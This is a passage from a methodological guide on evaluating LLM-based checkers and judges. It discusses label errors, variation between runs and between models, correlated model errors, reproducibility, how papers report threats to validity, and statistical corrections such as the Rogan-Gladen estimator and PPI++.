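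The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. The gaps are small, and at the overall hallucination rates, the test set would contain only about six hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-3.5. The reversal disappears at thresholds of 0.6 and above. Shen defends 0.4 as the only threshold at which all six models show the expected direction. This argument is circular, because the direction "expected" for the GPT and Mistral models is the reversal found at 0.4. The detector also separated the two kinds of answer poorly, even for the Llama models.

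All six answer models are old, but RankJudge's ranking of current judges also changed depending on which model wrote the conversations. Researchers therefore need to vary both the checker's backbone model and the model whose output it checks before claiming that the checker works in general.

### Testing Creed with a second backbone

The study of Creed, the code auditor that infers developers' assumptions, gives good evidence about methods that use the same underlying model, but much less about LLMs in general. Liu and Böhme ran Creed and four other methods on the same 50 vulnerable functions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Creed explained 39 of the vulnerabilities, a security prompt that used the model's thinking mode explained 34, and the other three methods explained 27, 21 and 1.

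All five methods used the same model, so Creed's lead can't be due to a stronger one. Its lead over the thinking-mode prompt could still be due to chance. Even if Creed explained all 34 vulnerabilities that the prompt did, plus five more, two equally good methods would produce a difference this one-sided about 6% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if each method explained some vulnerabilities that the other missed.

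Liu and Böhme chose GPT-5.4 as the judge because it came from another developer, and models may favour output from their own family. They checked every match the judge accepted and found only one mistake. In a random sample of 50 findings, the judge agreed with two blinded annotators on 48 and rejected a correct explanation in the other two. If that rate is typical, the judge wrongly rejected roughly 36 of the 912 findings from all five methods. Many of these may concern vulnerabilities that the same method had already explained in another finding. But the lead over the thinking-mode prompt is only five vulnerabilities, so a few wrong rejections could affect the comparison.

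Liu and Böhme also repeated the comparison using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the model inside the methods. Creed again explained the most vulnerabilities, but the paper gives no figures, so we can't tell whether its lead grew or shrank.

The repeat on DeepSeek makes it unlikely that Creed's advantage depends on a peculiarity of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it is weak evidence about how many other models would show the same advantage. If Creed were the best method on only half of all models, it would still win a test on one new model half the time. It would win on all of five randomly chosen models only about 3% of the time, so five successes would be much stronger evidence. A failure on DeepSeek would have been more informative than the success was, because one counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that a method is best with every model.

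Changing the model also doesn't test whether the result depends on which functions were chosen. If the 50 functions happen to suit Creed, it could perform best with every model and still lose its advantage on new code.

### Variation between runs and between models

The same model can give different verdicts when it judges the same item twice, so an evaluator who runs two models once each might mistake this random variation for a difference between them. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem with prompts, where a researcher who takes one output per prompt can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation.

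*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the variation by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers on 29 tasks. Each model judged each pair 50 times. The *flip rate*, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. It varied widely across tasks, with a median of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and a maximum of 56%.

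The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate, because either run could give the less common answer. If a judge chooses A in 86.4% of runs and B in 13.6%, two runs will differ with probability 2 × 0.864 × 0.136, or about 23.5%.

Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, which are hard to judge consistently, and both models are now old, so the 13.6% figure isn't a general rate for LLM judges. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between runs, so some of the flips may come from a preference for whichever answer appears first, which is a systematic bias and not random variation. With the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at 0, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

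Repeating the runs makes one model's verdict more stable, but it doesn't remove differences between models. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average. But with 50 runs each, the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks (76%).

The same distinction affects how researchers should spend a fixed budget. Suppose they test M models R times each and use the average score to estimate how well a method works with LLMs in general. If the models are a random sample, the variance of that average is

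σ_m²/M + σ_r²/(MR)

where σ_m is the standard deviation of the scores between models and σ_r is the standard deviation between runs of one model. More runs reduce only the second term. If σ_m is 5 points and σ_r is 2, then 20 runs of one model leave a standard error of about 5.0 points. Four runs of each of five models, also 20 in total, reduce it to about 2.3.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

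The formula assumes that the models are independent, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority verdict of 100 people.

Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of models. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

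n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. The nine models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

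Choosing models from different developers did not eliminate the correlation. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a comparison of other models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between the models.

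Wrong reference labels could explain part of the correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right appears to make the same mistake. Kohli found an effective number of 2.0 on RewardBench, where the nine-judge vote was wrong on 7.3% of items. Land and Bikel's audit flagged 4.0% of the RewardBench items it analysed as possibly mislabelled, so wrong labels may account for a substantial part of those shared errors. On the sentence task, some "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

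Studies of other tasks have also found that different models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

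For the same reason, tests of a method on several models are not fully independent replications. If most models overlook dropped conditions because they learned from similar text, an instruction to list the conditions may help all of them. That would be good evidence that the instruction helps existing models, but weak evidence that it would help a future model trained differently. Kohli's figure of 2.2 measures how often judges fail on the same items, so it can't be used as the number of independent replications that nine models provide. That number depends on whether the advantage of one method over another varies between models, which researchers can measure directly by reporting the advantage for each model separately.

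### When a hosted model changes

Hosted models can change without notice, so even the claim that a prompt works with a particular model may stop being true. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the model version and the prompt, but warns that recovering an older model can be difficult. Once the developer has replaced or withdrawn the version used in a study, nobody can repeat the study exactly. Researchers can avoid this by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy of the weights.

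An unannounced update can also distort a comparison between two methods. If an evaluator tests one method in March and the other in June, the model may have improved in between, which would make the method tested later look better than it is. Running both methods on each item at about the same time largely avoids this problem.

To detect an update, an evaluator can save a model's verdicts on a fixed set of items and repeat the test later. They also need to know how often the verdicts normally change between runs. If two runs on the same day usually differ on 5% of items, about 25 verdicts in a set of 500 will change by chance, usually between 15 and 35. If 60 change, the model or the software around it has probably changed. If 30 change, there may have been no update, or one too small for this test to detect.

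## How papers report these threats

Papers seldom warn readers that their results may depend on one model. Gomes and colleagues looked for warnings about LLMs in 50 software engineering papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers used LLMs for 69 research tasks, such as classifying bug reports or screening articles for a literature review. ChatGPT accounted for 38 of the 62 uses of a model, but only one paper mentioned that its findings might depend on the model.

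### Stated threats in 50 papers

Papers reported at least one threat from using an LLM for 30 of the 69 tasks (43.5%). They did so for 22 of the 42 tasks that the LLM mostly carried out alone, but for only 3 of the 13 where it assisted a person. In another 13 tasks the LLM acted as an evaluator, the role closest to a checker's, and papers reported a threat for 5 of them. If those 13 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 68%.

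Gomes and colleagues got these figures by collecting the passages in which authors linked a threat to their use of an LLM, and assigning each passage to the task it concerned. A paper that used an LLM for two tasks but discussed threats for only one therefore counts once as reporting a threat and once as not. One researcher sorted the 33 passages into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting in two rounds. They then matched each passage to a type of validity. Sixteen passages concerned construct validity, 8 internal validity, 6 conclusion validity and 1 external validity. The other two went into categories used only for literature reviews.

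Authors may report construct problems more often because these are easier to see. Ten of the 33 passages were about wrong labels, which a researcher can find by reading a few items. To find out whether a result depends on the model, the researcher has to repeat the work with another model.

The counts by validity type are approximate. The paper doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed, and some passages could reasonably be classified under a different type. For example, Gomes and colleagues put warnings about prompt wording under construct validity or data extraction, while Baltes and colleagues list dependence on the tested settings, including the system prompt, as a threat to external validity. Moving all three prompt warnings to external validity would raise its count from one to four, which is still low.

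The review also covers only what authors wrote, so a team that checked every label by hand and saw no remaining threat counts the same as a team that never considered the question. Most of these LLMs were used to prepare data for a study of something else. When a checker is under test, its errors are the main result, so authors can hardly avoid discussing them. The 43.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often papers about checkers report threats.

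### Pitfalls that reviewers looked for themselves

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviews 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, all of which relied on LLMs for their main contribution. Two reviewers read each paper separately, looked for nine pitfalls, and then discussed their differences. They judged whether a pitfall was present even if the paper didn't mention it.

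Every paper had at least one pitfall. The papers discussed 15.7% of the pitfalls, or about 41 of 261. The table shows the five pitfalls that matter most for checkers, and includes cases that the reviewers rated as partly or likely present.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model not identified precisely | 62 | 0 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 47 | 10 |
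| Findings extended to untested models | 34 | 5 |
| One fixed prompt, or a prompt unsuited to the task | 23 | 5 |
| Unchecked labels written by an LLM | 15 | 9 |

Authors who notice that they have left out the model version can add it, so they would rarely discuss the omission as a limitation. This may explain the zero in the first row.

Authors were most aware of the risk in labels written by an LLM. But neither review counted errors in labels written by people or inferred from software patches, so it is unknown how often papers discuss them. Those errors caused much of the trouble for fact verifiers and vulnerability detectors.

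Evertz and colleagues also measured how much a missing version number can matter. They rebuilt a published detector of hateful tweets, whose paper had named the model only as GPT-4, and ran it with three OpenAI models. It found 82% of the 156 hateful tweets with gpt-4-0613, 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview, and 62% with the later GPT-4.1. Some of the difference comes from what each model counts as hate. GPT-4.1 called one abusive tweet about an unvaccinated person toxic but not hateful, while gpt-4-0613 classified it as hate. The researchers acknowledge that adjusting the prompt for each model might have narrowed the gap.

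Evertz and colleagues also tried to measure contamination, which is harder. When they added a fifth of the test items to a small model's training data, its F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on three vulnerability datasets, including PrimeVul. They then gave seven other models the first half of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from PrimeVul and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. Evertz and colleagues call this strong evidence against leakage. It is good evidence that the models can't recite PrimeVul, but a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

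### Running published studies again

Some authors warn that their results cannot be reproduced exactly, but expect a repeat to come close. For example, Pirzada and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper on program verification that "similar results should be obtainable". *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) quotes this remark and tests the same expectation on other studies.

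Researchers examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 could be run. The researchers partly reproduced two of the five and failed to reproduce the other three. Among all 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, 15 had gaps that nobody could repair, and eight didn't name the model. An official badge for reusable materials was little help, because about half of the badged materials were incomplete, broken or poorly documented a year later.

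Angermeir and colleagues ran each study up to 30 times, within a budget of $500, and considered a published figure reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results. One study had reported that a model translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but the rate never exceeded 56% in 15 new runs.

Another of the five studies tested an LLM-based vulnerability detector. With one of its prompts, precision ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, while accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%. The detector probably flagged very few functions, so a few different verdicts changed its precision a lot. The published precision of 75.2% fell inside the range and counted as reproduced, but that figure alone did not show how much precision varied between runs.

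The failed reproductions don't show that the original figures were wrong, because a changed model or a faulty code repair could produce the same mismatch. The translation paper didn't give the exact version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also repaired or rebuilt some of the code for other studies, and deliberately didn't ask the original authors for help. Incomplete reporting makes it hard to tell whether a mismatch came from these changes or from a mistake in the original study.

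### Three threat statements examined

A useful threat statement lets readers judge how large the threat is and whether the study's precautions deal with it. Gomes and colleagues quote one from a study that used an LLM to classify software issues. Its authors validated the model on a labelled subset but warn that it "can still make misclassifications", which could affect "the robustness of our conclusions".

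The threat is clear, and checking a subset is a good way to measure it. But the statement gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell whether 2% or 20% of the labels are wrong. The check also leaves any errors in the rest of the data uncorrected. The authors don't identify a conclusion that might change, such as a comparison that uneven errors could distort, as in the party manifesto example.

The second statement is a warning that OpenAI's updates could alter the paper's results, despite the use of "the most up-to-date LLM available". It comes from the only paper in the review that raised model dependence. The threat is real, but using the newest model doesn't address it, because OpenAI can update or withdraw that model like any other. The statement also includes no estimate of the effect. The experiment with hateful tweets shows that a different model version can halve a checker's recall,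 though the effect on this paper's task could be much smaller.

Evertz and colleagues give numbers when they discuss the subjectivity of their own review. Agreement between reviewers averaged a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 over the nine pitfalls, and only 25 of 648 ratings went to a larger group for discussion. The kappa is useful evidence of moderate agreement. The second figure is less informative because it counts only the disagreements that two reviewers couldn't settle in conversation.

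The reviewers read the papers separately and then discussed them, which probably caught many oversights, but another team might still have reached different totals. The finding that every paper had a pitfall is fairly safe, since 62 of the 72 papers did not fully identify their model, which is easy to check. The share of pitfalls that authors discussed, 15.7%, is less certain. It would have been between 21% and 22% if the reviewers had left out the pitfalls they rated only "likely present".

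### Naming the claim at risk

"Our results may not generalise to other models" is true of almost every study, so readers learn little from it about the one they are reading. Suppose the developer of the bridge-claim checker wrote instead: "We tested the instruction to list conditions with one model. A stronger model may already look for conditions, so our claim that the instruction improves verdicts may not hold for it." Readers would then know which claim could fail and why, and that the accuracy measured with the tested model isn't affected.

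Authors sometimes name the results that a threat affects. In another paper that Gomes and colleagues quote, the authors had used ChatGPT to classify and summarise data collected from the web. They warned that this threatened "the quantitative correlations" they reported for their third research question. The warning doesn't give the size of the errors, but it shows readers which results to treat with more caution.

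### What the Baltes guidelines require

Baltes and 21 colleagues last revised their guidelines in June 2026. In the guidelines, "must" marks a requirement, usually to disclose something, and "should" marks a recommendation, usually about method. They expect authors who depart from a recommendation to explain why if the departure could weaken the study.

The guidelines distinguish seven ways of using LLMs in research, and a paper about a checker can involve several of them. For example, Creed is a tool and an LLM judge graded its findings, while the 50 vulnerable functions served as a benchmark. The table gives the main points for each use.

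| Role | Authors must | Authors should |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Report the model version, settings, and the criteria, scales and examples in the prompt; discuss known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and how far the judge agrees with experts | Check a sample of verdicts against human experts; compare open and commercial models |
| Tool | Describe the whole system, its prompts and what each model does; discuss dependence on commercial models and the effect of updates | Compare the tool with suitable baselines, including an open model where feasible |
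| Benchmark | Justify the choice of benchmark and metrics, for which earlier use by others is not enough; discuss construct validity, contamination and how well scores carry over to real tasks | Repeat the runs and report the spread; sort the errors by cause |

All papers must also state whether the authors assessed how well their results generalise to other LLMs and over time. This rule addresses the gap that Gomes and colleagues found, but authors can comply by answering "no".

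The same is true of many of the other requirements. A paper can disclose everything the guidelines demand and still contain no evidence about the size of a threat, because the guidelines only recommend most of the measurements. Baltes and colleagues chose this approach because they want reviewers to ask whether authors did what was practically possible, and not to reject work for missing an impossible standard. Any team can report its prompts, but a small one may be unable to pay experts or run a large open model.

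The guidelines list eight threats to construct validity, including unclear definitions, sensitivity to prompts and biased judges. The list omits wrong reference labels, although the guidelines mention elsewhere that HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, contained faulty test cases. An author who used the list as a checklist could therefore miss the kind of error that changed the ranking of fact verifiers.

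In their guidelines, Baltes and colleagues object to generic lists of threats. Many papers mention model bias, random variation and contamination without connecting them to the study's own choices, so reviewers cannot tell which risks applied. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a formulaic limitations section as more serious than any single missing limitation, and as possible grounds for major revision.

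### The dispute over the format

According to Baltes and colleagues, Verdecchia and others argue that threats sections too often read like "laundry-lists", and Lago and others found support for this in a decade of award-winning papers from a leading software engineering conference. Some researchers think the usual format encourages such lists. Robillard and others would replace the standard validity categories with a discussion of trade-offs in the study's design. An author might explain, for example, why they spent a fixed budget on more runs of one model instead of on more models, and what that choice left unknown.

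Baltes and colleagues replace conclusion validity with reliability, keep the other categories, and add ethical, regulatory and environmental concerns. For studies that nobody can repeat exactly because a commercial model keeps changing, they also recommend criteria from qualitative research, such as whether another person could trace how the researchers reached their findings.

The categories help people notice what is missing. Because Gomes and colleagues had sorted the threats by type, they could see that authors neglected external validity. But dividing the section by category can separate problems that affect the same claim. Authors can avoid this by using the categories as a checklist while they plan the study, then organising the section around their claims.

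### A model statement

The following statement is for an invented checker, ConditionCheck, which decides whether a press release supports a claim.

> We make two claims about ConditionCheck when it runs on Model A (version of 3 September 2026). Its accuracy on a public benchmark of 1,000 items is 0.88, and the instruction to list a document's conditions accounts for 4 points of that. Wrong labels mainly affect the first claim. Two annotators relabelled 200 random items without seeing the original labels or our verdicts, and found 14 wrong labels (7%, plausible range 4% to 11%). Correcting these raised accuracy on the sample from 0.88 to 0.93 and the gain from 4 points to 5. The second claim depends on the model. The same instruction gained 3 points with Model B and nothing with Model C, so we do not claim that it helps LLMs in general. The benchmark was public before Model A's training ended,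 and we could not rule out that the model had memorised some labels. This would probably raise the scores with and without the instruction, so it threatens the accuracy figure more than the gain. We tested only press releases and make no claim about other documents, such as contracts or medical records.

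## Ways to reduce the threats

An evaluator can reduce most of these threats by following five steps in order. The order matters most at the start, because an evaluator who sees the scores before choosing a criterion will know which checker it favours.

### Trace the labels and fix the criterion

Tracing a label means finding out who or what assigned it, under which instructions, and what happened to the item afterwards. An evaluator can read the benchmark's documentation and then follow about 20 items back to their source. This would have exposed several of the problems described in earlier sections. The textbook behind JudgeBench's hawk question gives the right answer, and the error entered with MMLU-Pro's ten-option version. Anyone who opened a few of the commits behind BigVul would have seen functions labeled "vulnerable" in which developers had only changed a debugging message. Labels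 with the same origin tend to have the same faults, so tracing also shows which groups of items to audit separately.

The evaluator then writes down the criterion, including its hard cases. For the bridge benchmark, the criterion should state whether a claim that drops a condition counts as supported, how to handle ambiguous items, and which score decides the comparison. A dated copy, saved before any checker runs, lets readers confirm that the results did not influence the definition. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of Lean checkers has no such copy, although most of its reversal came from a stricter definition. If a better definition emerges later, the evaluator can report the scores under both.

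Before collecting data, researchers should also fix a rule for choosing models and commit to reporting every model they run. Zhang and Martinez (2025) did both when they tested seven open-weight models as judges in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*.

### Audit a random sample blind

The next step is to estimate how many labels are wrong. The evaluator draws items at random from the whole benchmark, including those on which the checker and the label agree, because auditing only the disagreements would favour the checker. Two people then label each item separately, using only the document, the claim and the written criterion, because seeing the original label or any checker's verdict could sway them. A third person settles their disagreements.

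An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that every label is right. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random items is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n.

If the auditors find no wrong labels among 100 items from the bridge benchmark, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30 wrong labels in the full set of 1,000. Lowering this upper bound to 1% requires auditing 300 items and finding no wrong labels. If the auditors find one wrong label among n items, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it rises to about 6.3/n.

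The rule assumes that the auditors catch every wrong label. If they catch only 80% of them, a clean sample of 100 items gives a bound of 3.75%. The bound is also much looser for a rare class. A random sample of 100 would contain only about 20 "unsupported" labels, so the bound for that class would be 3/20, or 15%. An evaluator who wants to report recall on unsupported claims should draw a separate sample of them.

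Comparing two checkers takes less work when there are only two possible verdicts, because only the items on which they disagree affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 items, relabelling those 100 blind is enough to correct the measured difference. Relabelling only these items doesn't favour either checker in advance, because exactly one of them is right on each item. However, it doesn't measure either checker's overall accuracy.

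### Test whether the conclusion survives plausible errors

An evaluator who has estimated the error rate of the labels or verdicts can simulate its effect by flipping them at random at that rate and recalculating the scores. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how often the conclusion holds.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of an LLM-based verifier by comparing its marks with those of bankers. The benchmark has 100 investment-banking tasks, in which AI agents produce spreadsheets, slides and reports, and the verifier marks each result against about 150 pass-or-fail criteria. Two bankers independently marked 1,356 criteria from 13 tasks, and a third resolved their disagreements. The verifier matched the final labels on 88.2% of the criteria, but it passed 18.6% of those the bankers had failed.

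The researchers then ran 500 simulations, changing each verdict with a probability that depended on the type of criterion and on whether the verifier had passed it. GPT-5.4 stayed first and GPT-5.2 second in all 500, and only the third, fourth and fifth places changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were 0.4 points apart, swapped places in 6.8% of the runs.

The simulation was almost certain to leave the top two places unchanged. It treats errors as independent, and independent errors largely cancel when each model's score averages about 15,000 verdicts in each of three runs. By a rough calculation, a 12% error rate would typically move a score by only 0.15 points, and GPT-5.4 led by 2.0.

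*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests models' safety in ten countries, used simulations to check whether random errors by its judge could change one of its main findings. Among 27 locally developed models, those that rarely gave harmful answers often gave irrelevant or incoherent ones instead (a correlation of −0.81). The judge, GPT-5.2, had agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses to harmful requests. In 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped the judge's verdicts at the observed disagreement rates, the correlation averaged −0.806 and was never weaker than −0.766. Choi and colleagues note that this supports robustness to random errors but doesn't rule out systematic bias.

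Random flips shrink the gaps between models but seldom change the order. An error that systematically affects one model more than another doesn't average out on a larger benchmark. Models fail roughly half the criteria in BankerToolBench, so GPT-5.4's 2.0-point lead over GPT-5.2 could come entirely from the verifier wrongly passing its failures about four percentage points more often, perhaps because it preferred GPT-5.4's formatting. None of the 500 simulations included such a difference.

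To test for systematic error, the evaluator can calculate how many wrong labels would overturn the conclusion if they all favoured the same side. Suppose a new prompt raises the bridge checker's score by 4 points, or 40 items in 1,000. Each wrong label that favours the new prompt adds two items to the gap, so 20 such labels could account for the whole gain. If an audit of 100 items finds no wrong labels, there could still be up to 30 in the full 1,000, so the audit can't rule this out. If an audit of 300 finds none, there could still be about 10, which is too few to account for the gain.

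### Correct a rate for the checker's errors

People often use a checker to estimate a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's claims that are unsupported. The share that the checker flags is usually a biased estimate, but a standard formula can correct the bias.

The formula uses two properties of the checker. *Sensitivity* is its recall on unsupported claims, and *specificity* is its recall on supported ones. If the true rate of unsupported claims is θ, the checker flags some of them correctly and also flags some supported claims by mistake:

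observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this estimator to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags supported and unsupported claims at the same rate.

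In the first section's example, the checker caught 140 of 200 unsupported claims and passed 760 of 800 supported ones, so its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.95. Suppose it flags 8% of 10,000 claims from a chatbot. The corrected rate of unsupported claims is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.65, or 4.6%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. With this checker, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below about 14% and too low when it is above.

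The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one appears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for error in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In this example, the interval is roughly 2% to 7%. An interval based only on the 10,000 raw verdicts would be 7.5% to 8.5%, which excludes the corrected rate. About 85% of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so further human labels should go mainly to supported claims. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to find out where more labels would help most.

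Sometimes it is better to ignore the checker and estimate the rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated when this is true, assuming an unlimited supply of machine verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected checker estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

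### When the error rates shift

The formula still works if the true rate changes between the human-labelled set and the new data, but not if the checker's sensitivity or specificity changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the formula to 65,704 pairs taken from reviews of scientific papers, lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. Suppose chatbots A and B both make unsupported claims 20% of the time, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of the supported claims from each. It catches 70% of A's unsupported claims but only 50% of B's, because B words them so much like the source. The checker then flags 18% of A's claims and 14% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 20% for A and 13.8% for B, so the correction widens a false gap from 4 points to 6.2.

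*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more severe case in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a Youden's J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When the correction used shared error rates for the two models, it put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded any lead for Gemma.

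Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler had better results with *PPI++*, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = labelled rate + λ × (checker's rate on all items − checker's rate on labelled items)

PPI++ gives the checker's labels a weight, λ, that shrinks towards zero when the checker is poor, so the estimate then relies more on the human labels. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval also did not contain the true difference.

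PPI++ needs a new labelled sample for each model, and Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates become biased if the true rate in the sample differs from the rate in the new data. The older formula can reuse one labelled set across models, but only if the judge's error rates are stable across them. An evaluator can't know that without labelling some outputs from each model, which is much of the work that reuse was meant to avoid. Even then, a small test can miss a shift in the error rates. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in the judge's error rates, but the shared correction turned a true difference of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points.

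Another option is to correct each group of items separately. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that looks for groups of comparisons on which a judge is systematically wrong and adjusts the judge's probabilities for each group. The guarantees are weaker for rare groups, which also have less data for estimating the errors.

### Regression and latent-class corrections

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested a correction that estimates many error rates at once. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty student Python programs and then judge one another's feedback. The judges usually accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Youden's J was therefore only about 0.2, so the simple formula would magnify any error in the observed rate about fivefold.

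The regression applies the same equation as the formula to every pair of writer and judge. It estimates the 14 rates of valid feedback and 28 judge error rates that best explain the 196 observed acceptance rates. Human labels for some of the writers keep the judges' leniency from biasing the estimates. Without human labels, the estimated share of valid feedback was off by up to 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five writers, the error for a sixth writer was 1.2 points. The best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges did, was off by up to 2.8 points.

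The 1.2-point error is an average over six tests, each with one writer held out, so the error for a single writer may be larger. The six writers were also similar, with five of them between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. Guessing the mean of the other five for each held-out writer would have been off by 2.3 points on average, and guessing the median by 1.8, so the regression's advantage is modest. The regression also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every writer, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

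A *latent-class model* can estimate a checker's error rates without human labels. It treats the right label as unknown and infers the error rates from repeated verdicts on each item. The simplest version assumes that the repeats are independent once the right label is fixed. Zhang and Martinez tested this with 52,500 verdicts on whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the balanced half of their benchmark, the repeats were so strongly correlated that ten of them provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The simple model therefore treated consistency as evidence of accuracy and underestimated the combined error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the true value.

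Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation, which requires at least five verdicts per item. On the balanced data, about 90% of the intervals then contained the true value. The model's estimate of the share of correct answers still depended heavily on the quality of the judge. It was off by an average of 2.7 points when Youden's J was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when J was below 0.2. Where J was above zero, giving the model the right label for 10% of the items reduced the average error from 12.2 points to 2.7. This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose labelled items with the same mix of right and wrong answers as the whole set, which an evaluator couldn't do in practice.

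| Correction | Human labels needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rate formula | One set with enough items of both kinds | The checker's error rates don't change |
| PPI++ | A random sample for each model | The sample represents the model's other outputs |
| Regression | All outputs from at least one model, preferably several | Each judge's error rates are the same for every model |
| Latent-class model | None, though a few help greatly | The judge accepts right answers clearly more often than wrong ones |

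For most evaluators, the safest choice is to have humans label a random sample of outputs from each model. The regression is worthwhile mainly for teams that already have labels for several models and often test new ones.

### Repeat with other models and newer items

The last step is to repeat the comparison on the same items with backbone models from at least three developers. At least one model should have open weights, so that other people can repeat the test later.

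Choi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B as judges on part of their data. On 500 responses to harmful requests, the judges' kappas with human annotators ranged from 0.59 to 0.69. Gemini and Qwen agreed with each other much more closely, with a kappa of 0.84. Different models can share errors, so their agreement can't replace human labels.

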